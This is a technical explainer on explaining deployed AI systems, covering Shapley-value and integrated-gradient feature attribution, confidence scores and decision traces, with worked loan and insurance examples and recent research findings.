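# Explaining the outputs of deployed AI systems with feature attribution, confidence scores and decision traces

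## The parts of a deployed AI system and the questions an explanation must answer

Explainable AI is the field of research and engineering that aims to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of the research is about single models, but a company that deploys a model runs a pipeline of programs that collect data, prepare it, run the model and turn the result into an action. Faults can arise at any step. Software architects add three kinds of component to explain, audit and debug such a pipeline. Feature attribution gives each input of a model a number for how much it affected a particular output. Confidence scoring gives an output a number meant to show how likely it is to be correct. Decision tracing records the steps that led to the output.

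*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an explanation broadly, as evidence, support or reasoning about a system's output or process. Attributions and confidence scores concern the output, and traces concern the process. The vocabulary is not settled. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework the agency is now revising, associates transparency with the question of what happened, explainability with how, and interpretability with why. But seven of the fifteen language technology specialists interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable.

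### A loan service and an insurance assistant

Suppose a lender runs an automated loan service. An applicant fills in a form, a program fetches the applicant's credit history, and another program calculates monthly income, debt ratio (the share of income that goes to repaying debt) and missed payments in the past year. These three numbers are the features, or input variables, of a model that estimates the risk of default. The model is a tree ensemble. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the debt ratio exceeds 40%, that ends in a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, often hundreds.

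The sum is the model's score, its raw numerical output. In models of this kind the score is usually in log-odds and is then converted into a probability. If $p$ is the probability of default, the odds are $p/(1-p)$ and the log-odds are $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$. A score of −1.10 means odds of about 1 to 3, or a 25% probability of default. The trees' numbers can simply be added because log-odds can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The lender then applies a threshold, a cut-off that determines what action to take at a given probability. If the threshold is 20%, the service declines this applicant. The threshold is the lender's policy and not part of the model, so a full explanation of the refusal has to cover both.

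Suppose a customer reports water damage from a burst pipe, and an insurer's claims assistant uses a language model to draft a decision for a claims handler to approve. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large set of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers, with connection strengths that training has adjusted. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It produces text one token at a time, each time computing a probability for every possible next token. Engineers can also compute a neural network's gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Gradients are little help with a tree ensemble, because its output stays flat and then jumps as an input crosses a cut-off.

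The model's training did not cover this customer's policy, so the assistant relies on retrieval, a search step that finds relevant passages in the insurer's documents and places them in the model's input. The assistant also makes tool calls, in which the model writes a structured request, such as a request for the claim history, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model's input. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again.

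### Which inputs, how reliable, what happened

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" For the declined applicant, an attribution might assign +0.7 to missed payments, +0.4 to debt ratio and −0.2 to income. These figures are in log-odds and are measured from a baseline. If the baseline is the average applicant's score of −2.0, a default risk of about 12%, the three figures add up to the difference between that score and the declined applicant's −1.10. If the baseline is recently approved borrowers instead, the figures change even though the model and the applicant are the same. Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey of these methods that all of them rely on assumptions, and that anyone who reports an attribution should report its assumptions too.

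An attribution does not show how far to rely on the output. The 25% may do so, if about a quarter of applicants with that score go on to default. But the service will also produce a probability for an applicant unlike anyone in its training data. Phillips and colleagues propose that a system should operate only under the conditions for which it was designed, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence. In their example, a bird species classifier that receives a photograph of an apple should report that it found no bird. The insurance assistant has no ready-made confidence score. Its token probabilities measure how likely the next fragment of text is, not whether the customer's claim is valid.

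Some faults show up in neither the attribution nor the confidence score. For example, the assistant might refuse the burst-pipe claim because the search step fetched last year's policy wording, which contains an exclusion that the insurer has since dropped. The attribution could correctly show that the draft depended on the exclusion clause, and the confidence score could be high. Only a record of the steps, their order and the document versions used would reveal the mistake.

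Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, tested this division of labour. They first applied attribution to a conventional task, sorting job advertisements into IT and non-IT. When they perturbed the text, the ranking of important words stayed fairly stable with a simple model (a rank correlation of 0.86) but was less stable with a small neural network (0.61). They then tested an agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks. A second language model read the log of each run, without being told the outcome, and flagged six kinds of error. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of the runs flagged for losing track of the state of the task, compared with 73.5% of the others. The researchers then trained a simple model to predict success from the flags and applied attribution to that model. This ranked the error types sensibly across all runs, but it could not show where any particular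 run went wrong.

The numbers behind this are small. The two success rates work out at 6 of 16 runs and 25 of 34, or 31 successes in total, but the paper reports 28 elsewhere. A flag also does not establish a cause. Runs with flagged faults in their tool calls succeeded more often than runs without them (70% against 57%), possibly because those agents were attempting more complicated things. The basic point hardly depends on these statistics, though, because a ranking over many runs does not contain the sequence of events in one of them.

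### Who asks, and what they need

Four groups of people bring questions to these systems, and a good answer for one group can be useless to another.

| Who asks | About the loan service | About the insurance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer debugging it | Why are the scores so poor for self-employed applicants? | At which step did the wrong policy wording get in? |
| Operator acting on the output | Do I follow this recommendation or override it? | Which clause supports this draft, and does it really say that? |
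| Auditor | Which model version and threshold applied on the day? | Which documents did the assistant use, and who approved the refusal? |
| Person affected | Why did you turn me down, and are your facts about me right? | Why won't you pay, and how do I object? |

Historically, engineers received most of the explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Some twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They wanted help finding the inputs on which a model did badly, dropping redundant features, and noticing when incoming data had drifted from the training data. The other thirty or so described how their organisations had used explanations in practice. Feature attribution was by far the most common technique, and its main users were engineers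 checking a model before release. Of the eight deployments the study tabulates, five served engineers, the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none served borrowers, policyholders or people whose posts were deleted.

The interviewees held back because attributions often clashed with the judgement of domain experts, partly due to spurious correlations the models had picked up. Some explanations also took too long to compute, and some risked exposing private data. One insurer had hoped to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium. The calculation was slow, and when the insurer let it finish, the most influential customers were mostly outliers who affected every driver's premium alike, so they did not help explain any particular driver's premium.

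Those interviews predate language-model assistants, and most of the organisations with deployment experience belonged to a single non-profit network, the Partnership on AI. More recent evidence is mixed. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed fifteen people between December 2023 and September 2024 and found that the most common motive for explanation was justifying outputs to users and clients, followed by debugging. Eleven of the fifteen thought their current methods insufficient. However, the study did not count who received explanations. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) still describes deployments as favouring technical staff, but it relies on earlier work for this and includes no new count.

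Operators often have trouble understanding explanations. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed twenty finance professionals between April and November 2025. One had shown a bank's business team charts from SHAP, a popular family of attribution methods. The team was used to regression coefficients and could not follow the charts, so the interviewee ended up translating each one by hand into a plain category such as "linear" or "inverse". Response time also matters. Another interviewee doubted that anyone in customer service would use a tool that took an hour.

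A consultant in the same study, who certifies AI systems, described explanations that grow more technical as one traces a decision backwards. At the final step, the customer hears something like "no, because your balance is too low". Explanations of earlier steps are for developers and auditors, who need the technical detail. Labarta and colleagues write that auditors need to reconstruct the model, the state of the data and the configuration that produced a given explanation. They also argue that developers should have full access and end users a curated account. It is harder to establish from this literature what the person affected by a decision wants, because Evite and colleagues spoke to people who work in or for finance and not to their customers. That person may at least need to correct a wrong fact or contest the decision, and some laws require reasons.

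### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

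Faithfulness is also separate from whether the output is right. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. In the burst-pipe claim, for example, "The assistant refused because of an exclusion in last year's wording" is an accurate explanation of a bad refusal, and it is the explanation the engineer needs.

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better user performance does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had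 nothing to do with how the model worked. A more direct test is to erase the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes, though this assumes that each word contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be strictly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they ask for measures of degree that can show whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model and kind of input.

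Language models make the problem worse because they write fluent reasons on request. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training makes these self-explanations plausible by default, while researchers have neglected their faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. The problem also affects conventional systems. Some of the professionals Evite and colleagues interviewed use language models to turn Shapley values into readable prose, which can turn a faithful attribution into an unfaithful sentence. One of them insisted on constant manual checks for that reason.

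### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Even a completely faithful attribution describes the model, not the borrower. The +0.7 for missed payments means that they raised the loan model's score, not that they cause default. A lost job might cause both. If the lender deleted the missed payments from the record, the score would fall, but the applicant would be no more likely to repay. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) traces the confusion to standard training, which uses associations in the data regardless of what produced them. Changing one feature in the real world may also change others, which a calculation that varies one input at a time will miss.

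Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, show how far the two kinds of explanation can diverge. They define the causal effect of a feature $X_i$ on an outcome $Y$ as $E[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - E[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]$, where "do" means setting the feature to a value rather than observing it there. They then simulated small systems with known causes and compared these effects with attributions. A feature caused by the outcome received a high attribution, although changing it would not have changed the outcome. Conversely, a feature with a large effect received a low attribution when it affected the outcome only through another feature, because the model could use that other feature directly. In lending, for example, if losing a job led to default only through missed payments, employment status would add little to a model that already had missed payments as an input.

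The same researchers trained a neural network to estimate causal effects from ordinary tables of data. On new simulated data from linear systems, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, but this fell to 0.74 when there were hidden common causes. Part of the difficulty is that different causal structures can generate identical data, in which case the estimate depends on prior assumptions. So when a declined applicant asks what to change, the lender can run the model again with different inputs to find out what would change the score. But to find out what would make the applicant more likely to repay, the lender needs causal evidence that the model does not contain.

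## Computing feature attributions with Shapley values and integrated gradients

Attribution methods run a model on many altered copies of one input and turn the changes in its output into a number for each feature. Shapley values work with any model and can be computed especially fast for tree ensembles. Integrated gradients require a model with a usable gradient, which in practice means a neural network.

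### Dividing a prediction among its features

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group should divide what they earn together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is the average rise in profit when that employee joins. Feature attribution treats the features as the employees and the model's output as the profit.

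Suppose the loan service gives a new applicant a default risk of 0.70. Let I stand for income, D for debt ratio and M for missed payments, and suppose the model's output would be as follows if only some of these were known:

| Known | none | I | D | M | I, D | I, M | D, M | I, D, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default risk | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

These eight numbers make up the value function $v$, where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The three features together raise the risk by 0.50, which must be divided among them. If missed payments are added first, they raise the risk from 0.20 to 0.40, a contribution of 0.20. If they are added last, they raise it from 0.35 to 0.70, a contribution of 0.35. There is no reason to prefer one order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders.

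| Order | I | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, M | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| I, M, D | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| D, I, M | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| D, M, I | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| M, I, D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| M, D, I | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.275 |

The averages add up to 0.50. The general formula for feature $i$ among a set $N$ of $n$ features is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

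where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features it equals 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ has one member and 1/3 when it has two. For missed payments the sum is $0.20/3 + 0.25/6 + 0.30/6 + 0.35/3 = 0.275$, as in the table.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It considered all methods that explain an output as a starting value plus one number per feature, and showed that, for a given value function, only Shapley values meet three requirements. First, the starting value and the feature numbers must add up to the output. Second, a missing feature must get zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features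 are known, its number must not fall.

A single number per feature doesn't show how features work together. In the loan case, debt ratio alone adds 0.10 and missed payments alone add 0.20, but the two together add 0.40. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) separates out such effects with SHAP interaction values. The interaction between debt ratio and missed payments is 0.10, that between income and missed payments is 0.05, and that between income and debt ratio is zero. The ordinary Shapley values, 0.075 for income, 0.15 for debt ratio and 0.275 for missed payments, combine main effects and interactions. Subtracting half of each interaction from each of the two features involved leaves main effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20.

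### What a model outputs when some features are unknown

The uniqueness proof establishes how to divide the value function but not how to compute its values. Most models cannot run with income left blank, so an attribution method needs a rule for filling in unknown features, and three such rules are common.

The interventional rule keeps the applicant's known values, copies the unknown ones from other people in a baseline set, and averages the outputs:

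$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the applicant's known values and $X_{\bar S}$ holds the values copied for the remaining features. Chen and colleagues prefer the name "marginal" because the intervention changes the model's inputs, not anything in the applicant's life.

The conditional rule copies the unknown values only from people who share the applicant's known values:

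$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The path-dependent rule works only for trees. It follows the applicant's branch wherever the tree tests a known feature. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the proportion of training cases that went down that branch.

The rules give different answers when features are correlated. For example, a simplified model has two yes-or-no features, missed payments and a high debt ratio, but uses only the first. It outputs a risk of 0.50 for anyone with missed payments and 0.10 for anyone without. Of 100 past applicants, 40 had both problems, 40 had neither, 10 had only missed payments and 10 had only high debt, so the average output is 0.30. A new applicant with both problems gets 0.50, so the attributions for the two features must add up to the difference of 0.20.

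Suppose we know only that the applicant has high debt. Under the interventional rule, we draw the missed-payments value from all 100 past applicants, half of whom had missed payments, so the output stays at 0.30 and debt gets no attribution. Under the conditional rule, we draw it only from the 50 applicants with high debt, 40 of whom had missed payments. The output rises to 0.42, and debt gets some attribution because it is associated with missed payments.

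| Rule | Missed payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Conditional | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests only missed payments | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests debt first, then missed payments | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The two trees in the last rows produce the same output for every possible applicant. The second contains a redundant test, but its training counts show how often high debt and missed payments occur together, and the path-dependent rule uses those counts. That rule's attributions can therefore match those of either of the other rules, depending on how the tree is built.

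The right rule depends on the question. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the interventional rule for explaining the model and the conditional rule for exploring relationships in the data. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature needs the interventional rule, because it gives zero credit to a feature that the model ignores, while the conditional rule would give that feature some credit.

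However, the interventional rule can combine one person's income with another person's debts, so the model may have to score people unlike any in its training data. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, avoid the interventional rule for this reason and use the path-dependent rule as a convenient approximation to the conditional one. The exact conditional rule is hard to compute because few past applicants, if any, will have exactly the same income. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that conditional values are highly sensitive to such gaps in the data and can produce counterintuitive attributions.

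Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP values using the conditional rule, but they suggested assuming independent features to make the calculation practical, which turns it into the interventional rule. Readers therefore can't tell from the name SHAP which rule produced a set of numbers. According to its documentation, the SHAP software package currently defaults to the interventional rule for tree models if the user supplies a baseline dataset, and to the path-dependent rule otherwise. Two teams with the same model could get different attributions because only one of them supplied a baseline dataset.

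*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita et al., 2026) uses another rule, in which $v(S)$ is the expected real-world outcome if someone set the features in $S$ to the given values. This rule addresses the causal question that ordinary attributions do not answer, but it requires a causal model of how the features and the outcome affect one another.

Attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary a baseline of all zeros can be, using a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs. For a male subject, gender gets an attribution of zero if male is coded as 0, but −10 in the equivalent model that codes male as 1. A baseline of average values removes this discrepancy, but the average gender in such data is half male and half female, a value that no one in the dataset has. Using each person in a set of real people as a baseline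 and averaging the resulting attributions avoids that problem, but the user must choose which people to include.

### LIME, KernelSHAP and estimates from samples

Three features have eight subsets to evaluate, but 30 have more than a billion, so methods that treat the model as a black box can evaluate only a sample of them.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is an older method that does not try to estimate Shapley values. It makes altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and usually penalising complicated fits. That linear model's coefficients are the attributions. They therefore describe a simple imitation of the model near one input, and they depend on how the user defines "near".

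Lundberg and Lee found that a particular choice of weights makes this regression produce Shapley values, and they called the resulting method KernelSHAP. It drops LIME's complexity penalty and gives a copy with $k$ of its $M$ features present the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

When $k$ is 0 or $M$, the weight is infinite, so the fit must match the output exactly when no features are known and when all of them are. For the applicant with a risk of 0.70, the six remaining subsets each have a weight of 1/3. The least-squares fit gives each feature a value halfway between what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last. For income, that is halfway between 0.05 and 0.10, or 0.075. The other two values are 0.15 and 0.275, the same as before.

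The weights become very uneven as the number of features grows. With 15 features, a subset containing just one of them has about 1,700 times the weight of a subset containing seven. Small subsets show a feature's effect almost alone, and large ones show its effect when nearly all the others are known. LIME's usual weights favour only the large subsets, since those are closest to the original input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as one case of a general recipe, in which the user chooses a type of simple model, a way of altering the input and a measure of error.

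The results vary between runs because the program draws its sample at random. If it estimated the loan attributions from only two of the six orders, it would give missed payments 0.35 if both orders ended with that feature and 0.20 if both began with it, compared with the exact value of 0.275. Halving the typical sampling error takes about four times as many samples. KernelSHAP's regression usually needs fewer model runs than averaging over random orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found regression much more accurate than this averaging, both on a dense decision tree with 10 features and on a tree that used only 3 of 100.

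Attributions can also vary with the baseline set. SHAP's documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random baseline rows for interventional tree explanations. Drawing different rows will change the result of even an exact calculation, so an engineer who wants to reproduce an attribution has to keep the rows as well as the model.

### TreeSHAP

For tree ensembles, the TreeSHAP algorithm, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee presented in 2018, computes exact Shapley values under the path-dependent rule without sampling. Their example is a small tree that tests for fever first and outputs a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. Each combination of symptoms accounts for a quarter of the training cases, so the average output is 20.

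The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the algorithm can handle each tree separately, and within a tree each leaf (an end point with its output number). In the example, only the leaf with the value 80 matters. A patient with both symptoms passes the two tests that lead to it. Each test contributes a factor of 1 if its symptom is known. If the symptom is unknown, the factor is ½, because half the training cases go that way. The leaf contributes $80\times½\times½=20$ when nothing is known, $80\times1\times½=40$ when one symptom is known and 80 when both are. Each symptom adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30.

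The same approach works in a large tree. A leaf's contribution is its value multiplied by one factor for each feature on the path to it. Features not on the path don't affect that contribution, so they get no attribution from the leaf. Even if a model has 100 features, a path with six tests involves at most six of them.

Listing all subsets of the features on a path would still be slow when the path is long. TreeSHAP avoids this because the weight in the Shapley formula depends on how many features a subset contains and not on which ones. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

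1. It starts at the top of the tree and keeps one running total for each possible number of known features.
2. At each test it updates all the totals, using the factor for the feature being known and the factor for its being unknown. If the same feature has already appeared on the path, it first undoes the earlier update and then combines the two tests.
3. At a leaf it takes each feature on the path in turn, removes that feature's effect from the totals, and adds up what remains.
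4. It multiplies this sum by the leaf's value and by the difference between the feature's two factors, and adds the result to the feature's attribution.

For an ensemble with $T$ trees, at most $L$ leaves per tree and a maximum depth of $D$, the running time is $O(TLD^2)$, meaning it grows at most in proportion to $TLD^2$. Evaluating every subset of $M$ features directly would take $O(TL2^M)$. Lundberg, Erion and Lee explained one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

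TreeSHAP's speed advantage over sampling is just as large when there are many predictions to explain. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable AI for Trees* that low-variance sampling for a kidney disease dataset would take almost two days of processor time for ordinary attributions and more than three years for interaction values. TreeSHAP also returns the same numbers every time, so users do not have to check whether a sample was large enough.

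An earlier shortcut, the Saabas method, was also exact in this sense but considered features only in the order the tree tests them. In the example, it would give fever 20 and cough 40 only because the tree tests for fever first. When Lundberg, Erion and Lee asked 34 people to divide the 60-point increase, the most common answer was an equal split. The SHAP package still offers the Saabas method as a fast approximation, with a warning that it gives too much weight to tests low in the tree.

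### Quadrature-TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP slows down as trees get deeper, and its rounding errors grow. In May 2026, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, published a method that computes the same path-dependent values without either problem. It replaces the average over orders with an average over a participation probability $p$, the chance that each of the other features is known:

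$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 E_{T\sim p}\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\bigr]\,dp$$

Here $T$ is a random set that includes each of the other features independently with probability $p$. In the disease example, fever adds 20 if the cough is unknown and 40 if it is known. Its expected contribution is therefore $20(1-p)+40p$, or $20+20p$. Averaging this over $p$ from 0 to 1 gives 30, the Shapley value. In general, the average over $p$ equals the average over random orders, because choosing $p$ uniformly at random and then choosing the known features makes every number of known features equally likely, as a random order does.

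For any leaf of a tree, the expression inside the integral is a polynomial in $p$. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, can integrate polynomials exactly by taking a weighted sum of their values at a few fixed points. Eight points are enough for polynomials up to degree 15, which covers any path with up to 16 different features. Ten of the twelve models that Wettenstein and colleagues tested stay within that limit. The other two have paths with up to 18 and 48 different features, respectively, so in theory the result is an approximation. But the researchers found that eight points reduced the error to the level of ordinary rounding, and that more points brought no practical improvement.

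Because the number of points is fixed, the work at each node of the tree no longer grows with depth. Every node also uses the same arithmetic, which suits processors that perform one operation on several numbers at once. Rounding errors are smaller because the method multiplies positive numbers of moderate size, whereas TreeSHAP subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel out. On the deepest test model, TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32, but the new method did not.

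Wettenstein and colleagues measured speed on 1,000 rows per model. On a CPU, their method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. Explaining one large image-classification model took 5.6 seconds instead of 51.8. The smallest gain was on a model that already took only 0.003 seconds. On a GPU, the method was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as TreeSHAP's existing GPU version. For pairwise interactions, the speedup on a CPU ranged from 3.8 to 58 times, but on a GPU the method was slower in three of eleven comparisons.

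Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that, for single features, their calculation is algebraically equivalent to one that Li and colleagues had already derived from gradients. They added the fixed number of points, the extension to interactions and much faster code. XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles, adopted the method in version 3.3.0, released in June 2026 (XGBoost, 2026). The SHAP package calls XGBoost's own code when it computes path-dependent values for an XGBoost model, so many users will have received the change without altering anything. Version 3.4.0, released in August, extended the range of tree depths that the GPU code covers, according to XGBoost's release notes.

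The new method is faster and has smaller rounding errors, but it reproduces the path-dependent rule's inconsistencies. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can give different explanations for equivalent trees, as it did with the two loan trees above, and that people use it mainly because it is efficient. An engineer who needs the attribution to depend only on the model's inputs and outputs should supply a baseline dataset and use the interventional rule, whose running time grows in proportion to the number of baseline rows.

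### Integrated gradients

Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has gradients, and a program can compute them for all inputs in one pass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why the simplest approach, using the gradient at the actual input, fails. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1.

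Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the baseline to the input. The gradient at each point measures how sensitive the output is to feature $i$ there, and the factor in front is the total change in feature $i$. If $F$ is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, as most neural networks do, the attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

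Take the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$. With a baseline of (0, 0), the points on the line are $(2\alpha,3\alpha)$, so

$$IG_1=2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha=3,\qquad IG_2=3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=3$$

With a baseline of (1, 0), the points are $(1+\alpha,3\alpha)$, so

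$$IG_1=1\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha=1.5,\qquad IG_2=3\int_0^1(1+\alpha)\,d\alpha=4.5$$

Both pairs add up to 6 because the output is zero at both baselines, so completeness cannot be used to choose between them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, and both baselines here meet that condition. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal, such as a completely black image for a network that recognises objects. It is less obvious what counts as no signal for a loan applicant. Any feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, so if the baseline were the average applicant, an applicant with an average income would get zero attribution for income.

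In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$IG_i(x)\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the baseline (0, 0), 20 steps give each input 3.15 instead of 3, so the total is 5% too high. With 300 steps, each input gets 3.01. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Because of completeness, a user can compare the total with the difference in outputs and add steps if the two differ too much.

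Shapley values with the same single baselines would also give 3 and 3, then 1.5 and 4.5. The two methods can differ on other functions. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input ½ because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

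One practical argument for integrated gradients is the amount of computation Shapley estimates need. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time in even a single order would take 10,000 runs of the network. Those runs would also use images that mix original and baseline pixels, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Integrated gradients avoid these mixed images, although a photograph dimmed to half its brightness may also be unusual. Other paths from baseline to input would also satisfy completeness, but the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with identical roles and identical values.

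### Categories and words

A gradient requires an input that can change gradually, which a word or an employment status cannot do. Neural networks solve this by representing each word or category as an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns. Integrated gradients computes an attribution for each number in the list, and the sum is the attribution for the word or category. If the three numbers for "self-employed" received 0.20, −0.05 and 0.10, the category would get 0.25. The attributions for all the words or categories still add up to the total difference in output.

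For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding as the baseline for every word. No actual word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small values, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for a word that does not matter. They applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. The attributions showed that the network correctly linked "how many" to numerical answers, but also that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, an accidental association that an engineer would want to remove.

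Tree models often represent a categorical feature, such as employment status, as several yes-or-no columns, one for each status. Seldon's explanation software can add up the columns' Shapley values to give one number for the whole feature, which leaves the overall total unchanged. But if the calculation varies the columns separately, it may include people with two employment statuses or none. Treating employment status as a single feature from the start avoids these impossible cases and can give a different answer.

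### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

An attribution also depends on whether it divides the log-odds, the probability or the final decision among the features. The declined applicant from section 1 had a score of −1.10 in log-odds, against a baseline of −2.0. If the baseline is a single typical applicant and each feature adds the same amount of log-odds regardless of the other features, we can also compute the shares for the probability of default and for the decision to decline anyone at 20% or above.

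| Output explained | Missed payments | Debt ratio | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +0.70 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.90 |
| Probability, in percentage points | +10.2 | +5.8 | −2.9 | +13.1 |
| Decision (0 = approve, 1 = decline) | +0.83 | +0.33 | −0.17 | +1.00 |

The values in one row can't be converted into those in another by a fixed formula. The same +0.7 for missed payments raises the probability by 9.5 percentage points if it is added first and by 12.1 if only the debt ratio is already known, because a step in log-odds changes the probability most near 50%. In the decision row, a feature gets credit only when it moves the probability across the threshold.

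When the baseline is a set of applicants, a feature's attribution can even change sign depending on whether the explanation uses log-odds or probability. For example, if a model has one feature, and half the baseline applicants have a log-odds score of −4 and half have a score of 0, their average score is −2 but their average probability is about 26%. An applicant with a score of −1.5 is 0.5 above the average score, but their probability of 18% is below the average probability. The feature therefore appears to raise the risk in log-odds and lower it in probability. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found such disagreements about signs and about the most important feature when they explained different outputs of the same model.

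If the user does not make this choice, the software applies a default. According to SHAP's documentation, its tree explainer returns log-odds for an XGBoost classifier but probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest. The explainer currently supports probability output for XGBoost models only under the interventional rule, so a team that switches from log-odds to probability may also change the value function.

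## Running feature attribution inside a live service

After choosing an attribution method, a baseline and an output to explain, an engineer must decide when the service runs the calculation. It can run while the service handles the request, in a queue after the response, in scheduled batches, or only when someone asks for an explanation.

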